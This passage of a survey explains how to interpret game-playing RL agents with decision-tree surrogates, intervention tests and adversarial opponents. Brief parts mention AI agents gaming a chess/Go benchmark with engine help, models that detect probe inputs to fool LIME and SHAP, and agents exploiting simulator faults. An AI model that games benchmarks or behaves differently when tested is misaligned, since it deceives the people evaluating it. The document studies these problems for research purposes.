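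Ai and colleagues explain the results by two limits on what people can use. One is that applying a rule must take less mental effort than solving the problem directly. The one-move rule fails this condition, because a player would look for a winning move anyway.

The other limit concerns the number of possible rules a learner has to search through. They estimate the largest manageable number as

$$B = m^n p^{(1+j)n},$$

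where $n$ is the number of clauses (single if-then statements) that everyone in the group can take in, $m$ is the number of templates for a clause, $p$ is the number of basic concepts, and $j$ is the largest number of conditions in a clause. Here $m = 4$, $p = 2$ and $j = 2$, so each clause multiplies the number of possible rules by $4 \times 2^3 = 32$. Two clauses allow 1,024 rules and four allow about a million. The three-move rule has seven clauses when written out in full, which allows about 34 billion.

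They set $n$ at two for the online workers and four for the students, based on how much of the strategy participants could describe in writing. So the limit was fitted to these experiments and still needs testing on a new group. The three-move rule is both the longest and the one that requires looking furthest ahead, and either its length or the lookahead could have caused the harm. Comparing a long and a short explanation of the same positions would help separate the two effects.

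Few people could put the strategy into words. For two-move wins, 2 of 37 written answers from online workers who had received explanations were of high quality, compared with 1 of 33 from those who had not. For three-move wins, nobody in any group gave a high-quality answer. The written answers and the main test scores come from different subsets of the online workers, but together they suggest that people can get better at choosing moves without being able to state the rule.

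The finding matters for trees because the rules were correct. A completely faithful tree can also worsen its reader's decisions if the reader remembers only half of a long path and applies it with confidence. An analyst who wants a tree to improve decisions should therefore compare decisions made with and without it.

### Rules from simulations for decision makers

An outcome tree is usually meant for somebody who has to choose a plan. *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support* (Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2015) reports two experiments and a set of expert interviews on rules of this kind. The rules came from scenario discovery, the method described earlier for finding the conditions under which a plan fails.

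The experiments examined whether rules should combine several inputs into one, as an oblique split does. Users preferred combined inputs for their greater accuracy and simplicity, but mainly when the inputs were conceptually similar. By that standard, the difference between two forces' unit counts is a better feature than a weighted sum of unit count and sensor range.

In the interviews, experts found scenarios from traditional, qualitative planning easier to understand and most useful for deciding what to consider. They thought the simulation-based scenarios contained more relevant information and were more useful for weighing trade-offs and choosing between options. Parker and colleagues measured preferences and perceived usefulness, so their results don't show that anyone made a better choice.

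### Why node count is a poor stand-in

Trials with people are slow and expensive, so researchers often count a tree's nodes instead, as in the comparisons of VIPER's trees with smaller ones. In *Mental Model Alignment*, Wan, Liu and colleagues explicitly use depth and node count to measure cognitive load when they prune behaviour trees, which are plans that switch to a fallback when a step fails.

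Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, object that a reader working out one action doesn't visit every node. They separate the effort of working out a single action from the effort of reading the whole policy. Node count is a reasonable guide to the second but can be misleading about the first. If a share $q_\ell$ of states reach leaf $\ell$, and its path has $d_\ell$ conditions, the average number of comparisons per state is

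$$\bar{d} = \sum_\ell q_\ell d_\ell.$$

The balanced 15-node tree described earlier needs three comparisons for every state. If each question in the lopsided 15-node tree sends half of the remaining states to a leaf, that tree needs an average of $1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac14 + \cdots + \tfrac1{64}$ comparisons, or about two. It therefore takes less work to follow on average, although some of its rules are longer. An analyst can report this average next to the node count with almost no extra effort.

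Kohler and colleagues propose two measures that need no human readers. They rewrite each policy as a plain Python program with every calculation written out, then measure how long the program takes to choose an action and how many bytes it occupies. They produced roughly 40,000 policies, including trees, oblique trees, linear formulas and small neural networks. Without the rewriting, policies of the same type received almost the same score whatever their size, which contradicts earlier studies where people judged large and small models differently.

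These measures are fairer than node count for comparing a tree with a formula, but they don't account for what the features mean. The rewritten programs refer to features by position, so a tree that splits on "distance to the exit" scores the same as one that splits on an unnamed network output. If the names were written out, a longer, clearer name would add bytes and make the tree look less readable.

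Limits borrowed from research on memory don't settle the right size for a tree. Ai and colleagues describe an early chess-learning program that restricted each definition to seven clauses, give or take two. Wan and colleagues aim for about four levels in a behaviour tree. Clauses, levels and nodes are different units, and one familiar concept can replace several conditions. A chess master could not understand Quinlan's 177-node tree at all, but one tree isn't enough to tell how much of the difficulty came from its size.

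Kohler and colleagues cite user studies in which people found ordinary trees more interpretable than linear formulas, oblique trees and neural networks. They also cite the argument that a very deep tree can be harder to read than a compact network. Other work they cite warns that any such result holds only for the users, application and definition of interpretability studied.

The LunarLander trees in *ReShap* would be well suited to separating the effects of tree size and feature names. Their features are physical quantities, and one path in a printed tree amounts to a rule to fire the main engine if the lander is falling at a speed of at least 0.1 and its angular velocity is at most 0.02. Researchers could show this tree to two groups, one with the real feature names and one with numbered features, and do the same with a larger tree for two more groups. Everyone would first follow the tree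 and then predict the agent's actions without seeing it. Names may make little difference to following the tree, which only requires comparing numbers, but much more to remembering it and predicting the agent's actions.

Such a trial would need more people than either Ms. Pac-Man study had. If 90% of readers answered a question correctly with one version and 80% with another, the trial would need about 200 readers per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Asking each person several questions would reduce that number, but less than proportionally, because careful readers tend to get most answers right.

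### Reading the agent's own search

A large tree can still be useful if people can check it one step at a time. *Identifying Reasoning Flaws in Planning-Based RL Using Tree Explanations* (Lam, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that plays Tug of War, a two-player strategy game. Before each wave of troops, the agent searches two waves ahead. It considers 20 of its own actions and 10 of its opponent's for the first wave, then 5 and 3 for the second, so a full search contains 200 predicted states after one wave and 3,000 after two. The agent uses this search tree in choosing its move, unlike a surrogate, which is fitted afterwards.

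Three of the system's main developers and two of its designers spent about four hours looking for flaws. The interface first showed them only the best line of play, but they could open other branches. They focused on 13 lost games, especially the moments just before the agent's estimated chance of winning dropped sharply.

They found several errors that anyone who knew the rules could recognise. In one case the agent's model predicted that a damaged base would regain health, which is impossible in this game. In another, its predictions for the bottom lane changed with purchases that affected only the top lane. The study had no comparison group, and they had built the system themselves, so other people might find far fewer errors. But an action tree fitted to the same games could not have shown these errors, because they were in the agent's predictions and the tree would have recorded only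 what the agent bought.

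## Tests that intervene on the agent or search for failures

A tree can match an agent's actions in nearly every recorded state and still test features that don't influence the agent, because the records only show which features correlate with each action. To find out which features the agent responds to, an analyst has to change them and see whether its actions change, which is easy in a simulator.

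### Two features that go together

Suppose an alarm sounds in the courier game whenever the courier is within 3 squares of the guard. An analyst fits an action tree to the guard's moves and gets the rule "if the courier is within 3 squares, the guard chases it", with a fidelity of 98%. A tree that tested the alarm instead of the distance would have the same fidelity, because the two features agree in every recorded state, so the choice between them is down to chance.

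To find out which one the guard uses, the analyst takes 100 recorded states with the courier near and 100 with the courier far. The analyst then copies each state, switches the alarm in the copy, and queries the policy on all 400 originals and copies.

| Courier | Alarm | Source of the states | Guard chases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 3 squares | On | Recorded | 98 of 100 |
| Within 3 squares | Off | Altered | 7 of 100 |
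| Farther away | On | Altered | 95 of 100 |
| Farther away | Off | Recorded | 2 of 100 |

Turning off the alarm while the courier stays put cuts the number of chases from 98 to 7. With the alarm on, distance has little effect on whether the guard gives chase. The guard is responding to the alarm, so the tree, which predicts chases from distance, is right in 196 of the 200 recorded states but only 12 of the 200 altered ones. The printed tree doesn't show that a courier who disabled the alarm could usually walk past the guard.

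The analyst needs all four combinations because the guard might chase only when both conditions hold. If the alarm never fails in this game, the altered states cannot occur, so the test still shows which input the network uses but not how the guard will behave in actual play.

In *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (2021), Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues ran a test of this kind on two trained agents in a T-shaped maze with a reward pill at the end of one arm. Agent A had trained only in mazes where a sand floor meant the pill was on the left and a grass floor meant it was on the right. Agent B had trained with all four combinations of floor and pill position. In mazes like those A had trained in, both agents went left for a pill on the left with an estimated probability of 0.996, so a tree that tested the pill's position would have described either agent almost perfectly.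 The researchers then decided at random whether to move the pill, leaving the floor unchanged. B's probability of going left for a pill on the left stayed at 0.996, while A's fell to 0.536, close to chance.

### When a condition in an outcome tree is a cause

Analysts of outcome trees often find it easier to identify causes because they chose the starting conditions themselves. In the base-capture game, the analyst played every combination of unit count and sensor range equally often, so games with 16 or more attacking units had the same mix of sensor ranges as games with fewer. The attacker won 60% of the games with 16 or more units and 20% of the others. Apart from luck, the extra units caused the difference. Setting the starting conditions at random also balances the groups in a large enough sample.

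This causal reading holds only for these two agents in this simulation. The effect includes everything the extra units cause, such as a defender retreating when it sees a large force. It may build up gradually, so the sixteenth unit may not matter more than the others. The causal reading applies to the settings the analyst changed, but not automatically to features computed from them. For example, starting the courier closer to the exit may also put it farther from the guard, so an effect that seems to come from one distance may come from the other.

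An event that the agents bring about may be a cause of defeat or only a sign of a bad position. Suppose the attacker loses a unit before turn 10 in 400 of the 1,000 games and wins 25% of those, compared with 50% of the other 600. To test whether the loss itself matters, the analyst can save games at turn 9, make two copies of each, remove a unit from one copy and play both to the end. Déletang and colleagues describe a simulator built for such work, which can rewind a run, alter the state and start a new branch with the same random seed. If the attacker wins 50% of the untouched copies and 44% of the altered ones, the loss itself lowers the win rate by about 6 percentage points in such games, and most of the 25-point gap probably has other causes.

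An event near the top of a tree can even spoil the causal reading of a starting condition below it. Suppose the analyst sets the defender's sensors to short or long range at random, and fog, which the log doesn't record, covers half of the games at each range. The attacker wins whenever there is fog, and sensor range makes no difference to the result. The attacker loses a unit early only when the sensors are long-range and there is no fog. A tree fitted to 1,000 such games would have these rules:

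- If the attacker loses a unit early, the defender wins (250 games, all won by the defender).
- If the attacker loses no unit early and the sensors are long-range, the attacker wins (250 games, all won by the attacker).
- If the attacker loses no unit early and the sensors are short-range, either side may win (500 games, half won by each).

The attacker wins half of its games at either sensor range, but reading the last two rules causally would wrongly suggest that long-range sensors help it. Those rules cover only games without an early loss, which excludes the clear-weather games at long range but not those at short range. Restricting the tree to starting conditions prevents this error.

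### Changing the features that a surrogate relies on

Sieusahai and Guzdial (2021), in *Explaining Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents In The Atari Domain*, tested whether agents respond to the same features as their surrogates. They trained agents on 13 Atari games and split each frame into sprites, the separate figures on the screen, so that a tree for Breakout could test where the paddle was. In episodes held back from fitting, the trees matched the agents in between 58.0% and 99.9% of states. The intervention then went as follows:

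1. Fit an ensemble of 100 trees to the agent's actions, since a single tree offers too few ways to change a prediction.
2. In a recorded state, find the sprites that contributed most to the ensemble's prediction.
3. Replace the values of those sprites with values from other recorded states in 800 different ways, and keep the version that most weakens the original prediction.
4. Show the altered state to the agent and note whether its action changes.

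The agent was not queried until the last step. Across the 13 games, agents changed their action 72% of the time on average, ranging from 40.6% in Asterix to 94.6% in Ms. Pac-Man.

Sieusahai and Guzdial take this as a sign that the surrogate and agent decide in similar ways. It is some evidence, but they report no comparison with equally large changes to sprites that the surrogate ignored, and an agent that reacts to almost any disturbance would also score highly. That seems to have happened in Boxing, where the tree matched the agent in only 58.0% of new states, yet the agent changed its action in 86.0% of the altered ones. In Asterix, the tree matched the agent in 95.7% of new states, but the agent usually kept its action when the supposedly important sprites changed. The test also counts any change of action, whether or not the surrogate predicts that change.

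A small printed tree allows a stricter test. The analyst moves one feature just across a threshold, notes the action at the new leaf, and counts how often the agent switches to that action. As a control, the analyst makes a change of similar size to a feature the tree doesn't use. If the agent switches in 70% of the first cases and 65% of the second, the threshold explains little about the agent's behavior.

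### Overriding the agent's moves

Another kind of test changes the agent's action instead of the state. In *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement*, Tappler, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues (2025) extract if-then rules from an agent's play. One rule for a Pac-Man agent is not to go north if there is a wall to the north and no food in that direction. They rotate the rule to cover the other three directions, then let the agent play again while a program blocks the moves that the rotated rules forbid. If the agent scores significantly higher, it had learned to avoid walls in one direction but not in all of them.

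Software testers call an expected link between two related inputs a metamorphic relation. It helps when nobody knows the right answer to either input. An analyst needn't know the best move in a maze to expect that rotating the maze will rotate the move. (Tappler and colleagues present their work as the first use of the idea in reinforcement learning, but *Gimitest* (2026), which describes a tool for testing policies, cites uses from 2022 and 2023.)

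In six Pac-Man levels, between 8% and 16% of the rule sets improved the agent, compared with at most 4% of random rule sets. In five driving tasks, the range was 5% to 16%, and random rule sets did better in three of them. Each rule set had to pass a significance test at the 5% level. Tappler and colleagues ran about a hundred of these tests per agent in most tasks and mention no correction for doing so. Up to one in 20 rule sets that make no difference could therefore pass by luck, which is enough to explain the 5% in one driving task but not the Pac-Man results.

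Lopez-Miguel and colleagues adapted the method to continuous actions and did correct for the number of comparisons. They took rules from a surrogate, mirrored the conditions, and let the mirrored rules override the policy wherever they applied. In LunarLander, mirrored rules from ordinary trees improved the agent by at most 4.9%, but did so in all nine runs once the trees were deep enough. Rules from ORCAID, their own method, improved it by up to 8.2%.

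The surrogate doesn't have to be very faithful for this purpose. In Swimmer, where a jointed body propels itself through a fluid, an ORCAID model that divided the states into just two regions was often enough to expose a weakness. One such region seems to cover the moments when the body is folded and pushing forwards. If that region's formula also works better than the agent's own moves in the mirror-image states, the agent has probably not learned that the two sides are equivalent.

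A higher return shows that the agent could have acted better in those states, but not that it uses the rule's conditions anywhere, because the test replaces the agent's choice without examining what led to it.

### Opponents trained to beat one agent

All of these tests start from states that the agent visits in ordinary play. A determined opponent can take the game somewhere else entirely.

In *Adversarial Policies* (2020), Adam Gleave and colleagues trained new opponents against fixed agents that controlled simulated humanoids. In one game, a runner tries to get past a blocker. The newly trained blocker barely tried to block and instead crumpled to the ground in odd positions, yet the runner, which had learned to beat normal blockers, often fell over. When the researchers hid the blocker's position from the runner, it got past almost every time, so observing that position had caused its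 failures. These agents played below human level, however, and stronger agents might not have had such weaknesses.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) showed that a superhuman agent can have a weakness that an adversary can learn to exploit. In Go, players take turns placing stones and capture a group by filling every free point next to it. The researchers trained an adversary against a frozen copy of KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. The adversary could query KataGo's network but couldn't see its weights, the same access an analyst needs for DAgger. It learned to let KataGo surround a small group of the adversary's stones, then surround KataGo's ring in turn. KataGo has many chances to save the ring but doesn't respond in time. The adversary loses to amateurs, but according to the project's summary, *Adversarial policies in Go*, this "cyclic" attack wins more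 than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, and an amateur can copy it.

An analyst who had fitted trees to KataGo's ordinary games would have had no warning. If a position of this kind came up once in 10,000 ordinary games, a record of 1,000 games would have about a 90% chance of containing none. An outcome tree would show that KataGo beats weak players, and an action tree could reach high fidelity without any examples of the states where KataGo fails. DAgger wouldn't add those states, because it collects the ones that the tree's own mistakes lead to, not the ones that an opponent aims for.

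Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* The first came from KataGo's developer, who added hand-built cyclic positions to its training games. For the second, Tseng and colleagues trained an attacker and a defender against each other in turn for nine rounds. For the third, they built a new Go program on a vision transformer, a different type of network. They then trained a new attacker against each defence. The table gives the attackers' win rates. Visits measure how much the defender searches before each move, and KataGo is already superhuman at 64 visits.

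| Defender | Attack | Defender's visits | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | Original cyclic attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, December 2023, hand-built positions | Non-cyclic "gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023, hand-built positions | New cyclic attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, more such positions | New cyclic attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of training | Last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
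| After nine rounds of training | Separately trained cyclic attack | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Adapted cyclic attack | 65,536 | 78% |

More search often lowers the attacks' win rates. *Beyond the Board*, another account from the same project, reports that the new cyclic attack on the December 2023 version won only 27% of games at 65,536 visits. The win rate of the separately trained attack in the sixth row fell to 4% at 4,096 visits. The defences also worked well against attacks that the defenders had trained on. After nine rounds, the defender lost only a few per cent of its games to earlier attackers. But new variants that look almost the same to a person still beat it, and training the separate attacker took less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defender.

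Results against ordinary opponents still provide little evidence about this weakness. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, South Korea's top player, beat KataGo by four and a half points in the second game of a match, with a two-stone head start worth about 17 points. He had lost the first game on the same terms. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report, describes both games. A month later the eight-time world champion Ke Jie said in a livestream that people can now beat the best programs by playing in a deliberately chaotic, weak-looking way, even after giving the program nine stones, according to 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), a Chinese news report. This is one player's claim, not a measured win rate, but it is consistent with the trained attackers' results.

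Looking for failures can take less computation than training an attacker. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which needs no new training. It searches over a game's settings for situations that an agent handles badly, and keeps a varied collection of them. It found situations where a strong football agent passed to offside players or scored own goals.

An analyst can add such games to the records, with the opponent's identity as a feature, and refit the tree. The tree may then show where the agent fails, but only if the records include a feature that can describe those situations, such as whether a group of stones forms a ring.

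### Wins that depend on a fault in the simulator

Agents can also find states that the simulator's programmers never intended. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained teams to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable boxes and ramps. Hiders learned to shut themselves in, and some seekers then learned to climb a ramp onto a box and ride the box to the hiders' shelter. This worked because the simulator let agents push themselves along even when they weren't on the floor.

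An outcome tree might include the rule "if the seekers can reach a ramp and a box, the seekers win". The rule could be accurate on new games, stable across refits and causally correct, since removing the ramp would make the seekers lose. But the rule would describe the simulator and wouldn't help anyone design a real shelter. Intervening on the game doesn't expose this problem, because the fault is part of the game.

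To find out which of the tree's rules depend on a fault in the simulator, the analyst has to change the simulator. Watching a few games from each leaf will often reveal physically absurd behaviour. The analyst can then repair the fault, replay the same starting conditions with the same agents, and see which rules disappear. Retraining the agents in the repaired simulator shows what they would do if they couldn't exploit the fault. A second simulator written by somebody else can help catch faults that nobody has noticed, since it is unlikely to have all the same ones.

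A tree whose rules describe only the start of a game can also hide how an agent won. *CheatBench* (2026), a benchmark of reward gaming, gives AI agents favourable chess or Go positions against a strong engine, along with tools for reading files and making requests to other programs. It is meant to measure the agents' own play, but the instructions don't explicitly forbid help from an engine. If some agents used such help, a tree fitted only to starting positions and outcomes would mix their wins with honest ones. The analyst would also need the log of tool calls to separate them.

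### The case against explaining black boxes

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019) that people shouldn't rely on surrogates at all when the stakes are high. She points out that a surrogate can't be perfectly faithful, because then it would be equivalent to the original and nobody would need the original. If a surrogate agrees with the model 90% of the time, a reader usually can't tell which 10% of cases it gets wrong. Users also have to check two models instead of one.

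Rudin's best-known example shows the same problem as the alarm. COMPAS is a proprietary formula that some American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica fitted an approximation that used race, and they concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that race is correlated with age and criminal history in these data, so the approximation could use race even if COMPAS does not.

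Rudin proposes training a readable model from the start instead. She argues that such a model is often about as accurate as a black box when the data have meaningful features. This is less certain for games. VIPER needed a tree with hundreds of nodes to play even Pong perfectly, and nobody has shown that a tree small enough to read can play Go or Stratego as well as the best networks. A tree trained this way also wouldn't explain an agent that already exists.

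Someone can also choose a surrogate deliberately to mislead. In *Fairwashing* (2019), Ulrich Aïvodji and colleagues searched for and found readable rules that agreed closely with an unfair model but looked fair. The owner of a game-playing agent could do the same with a Rashomon set, which contains many trees of nearly equal accuracy. For example, a company could publish a tree that tests whether the opponent attacked first and withhold an equally accurate tree that doesn't.

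LIME and SHAP explain a model's decision by altering the input and observing how the output changes. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Dylan Slack and colleagues built models that detected these artificial inputs and produced unbiased outputs for them, while discriminating on real cases. An agent could in principle also detect the altered states in an intervention test and behave differently on them. Using states that can occur in real play makes this harder, as does comparing the agent's answers with its recorded moves.

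### Replies to Rudin

An analyst can avoid having to trust the tree by using it only as a source of hypotheses. The two-region Swimmer model describes its agent poorly, but it suggested a symmetry to test, and the test measured the agent's own return. If a hypothesis is wrong, the experiment fails and the analyst loses only a little time. However, an analyst who tests only what the tree suggests may never test a condition that it leaves out.

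Reporting fidelity for each leaf shows readers where a surrogate is wrong. Suppose a tree agrees with an agent in 90% of 1,000 states. One leaf might cover 900 of them with 873 matches (97%) and another the remaining 100 with 27 matches (27%). With both figures, a reader can rely on the first rule and ignore the second. Tappler and colleagues go further and discard every rule with accuracy below 90% or coverage below 1%. This leaves some states without an explanation, which is more honest than giving a bad one. But a leaf with 97% fidelity could still test the wrong feature, such as distance when the guard's action depends on the alarm.

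Letting the tree replace the policy is the reply closest to Rudin's position. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues suggest this for their rules, and in Mountain Car, where an underpowered car must rock back and forth to leave a valley, two rules did as well as the network they came from. The conditions in the tree are then the ones the agent uses, but a readable policy can exploit a simulator fault as easily as a network can. It may also be easier to beat. If each leaf gives one fixed action, an opponent who has the tree can predict every move, which is a serious handicap in a game like Stratego that rewards randomness. Such a tree needs to be tested against opponents trained to exploit it before anyone relies on its win rate.
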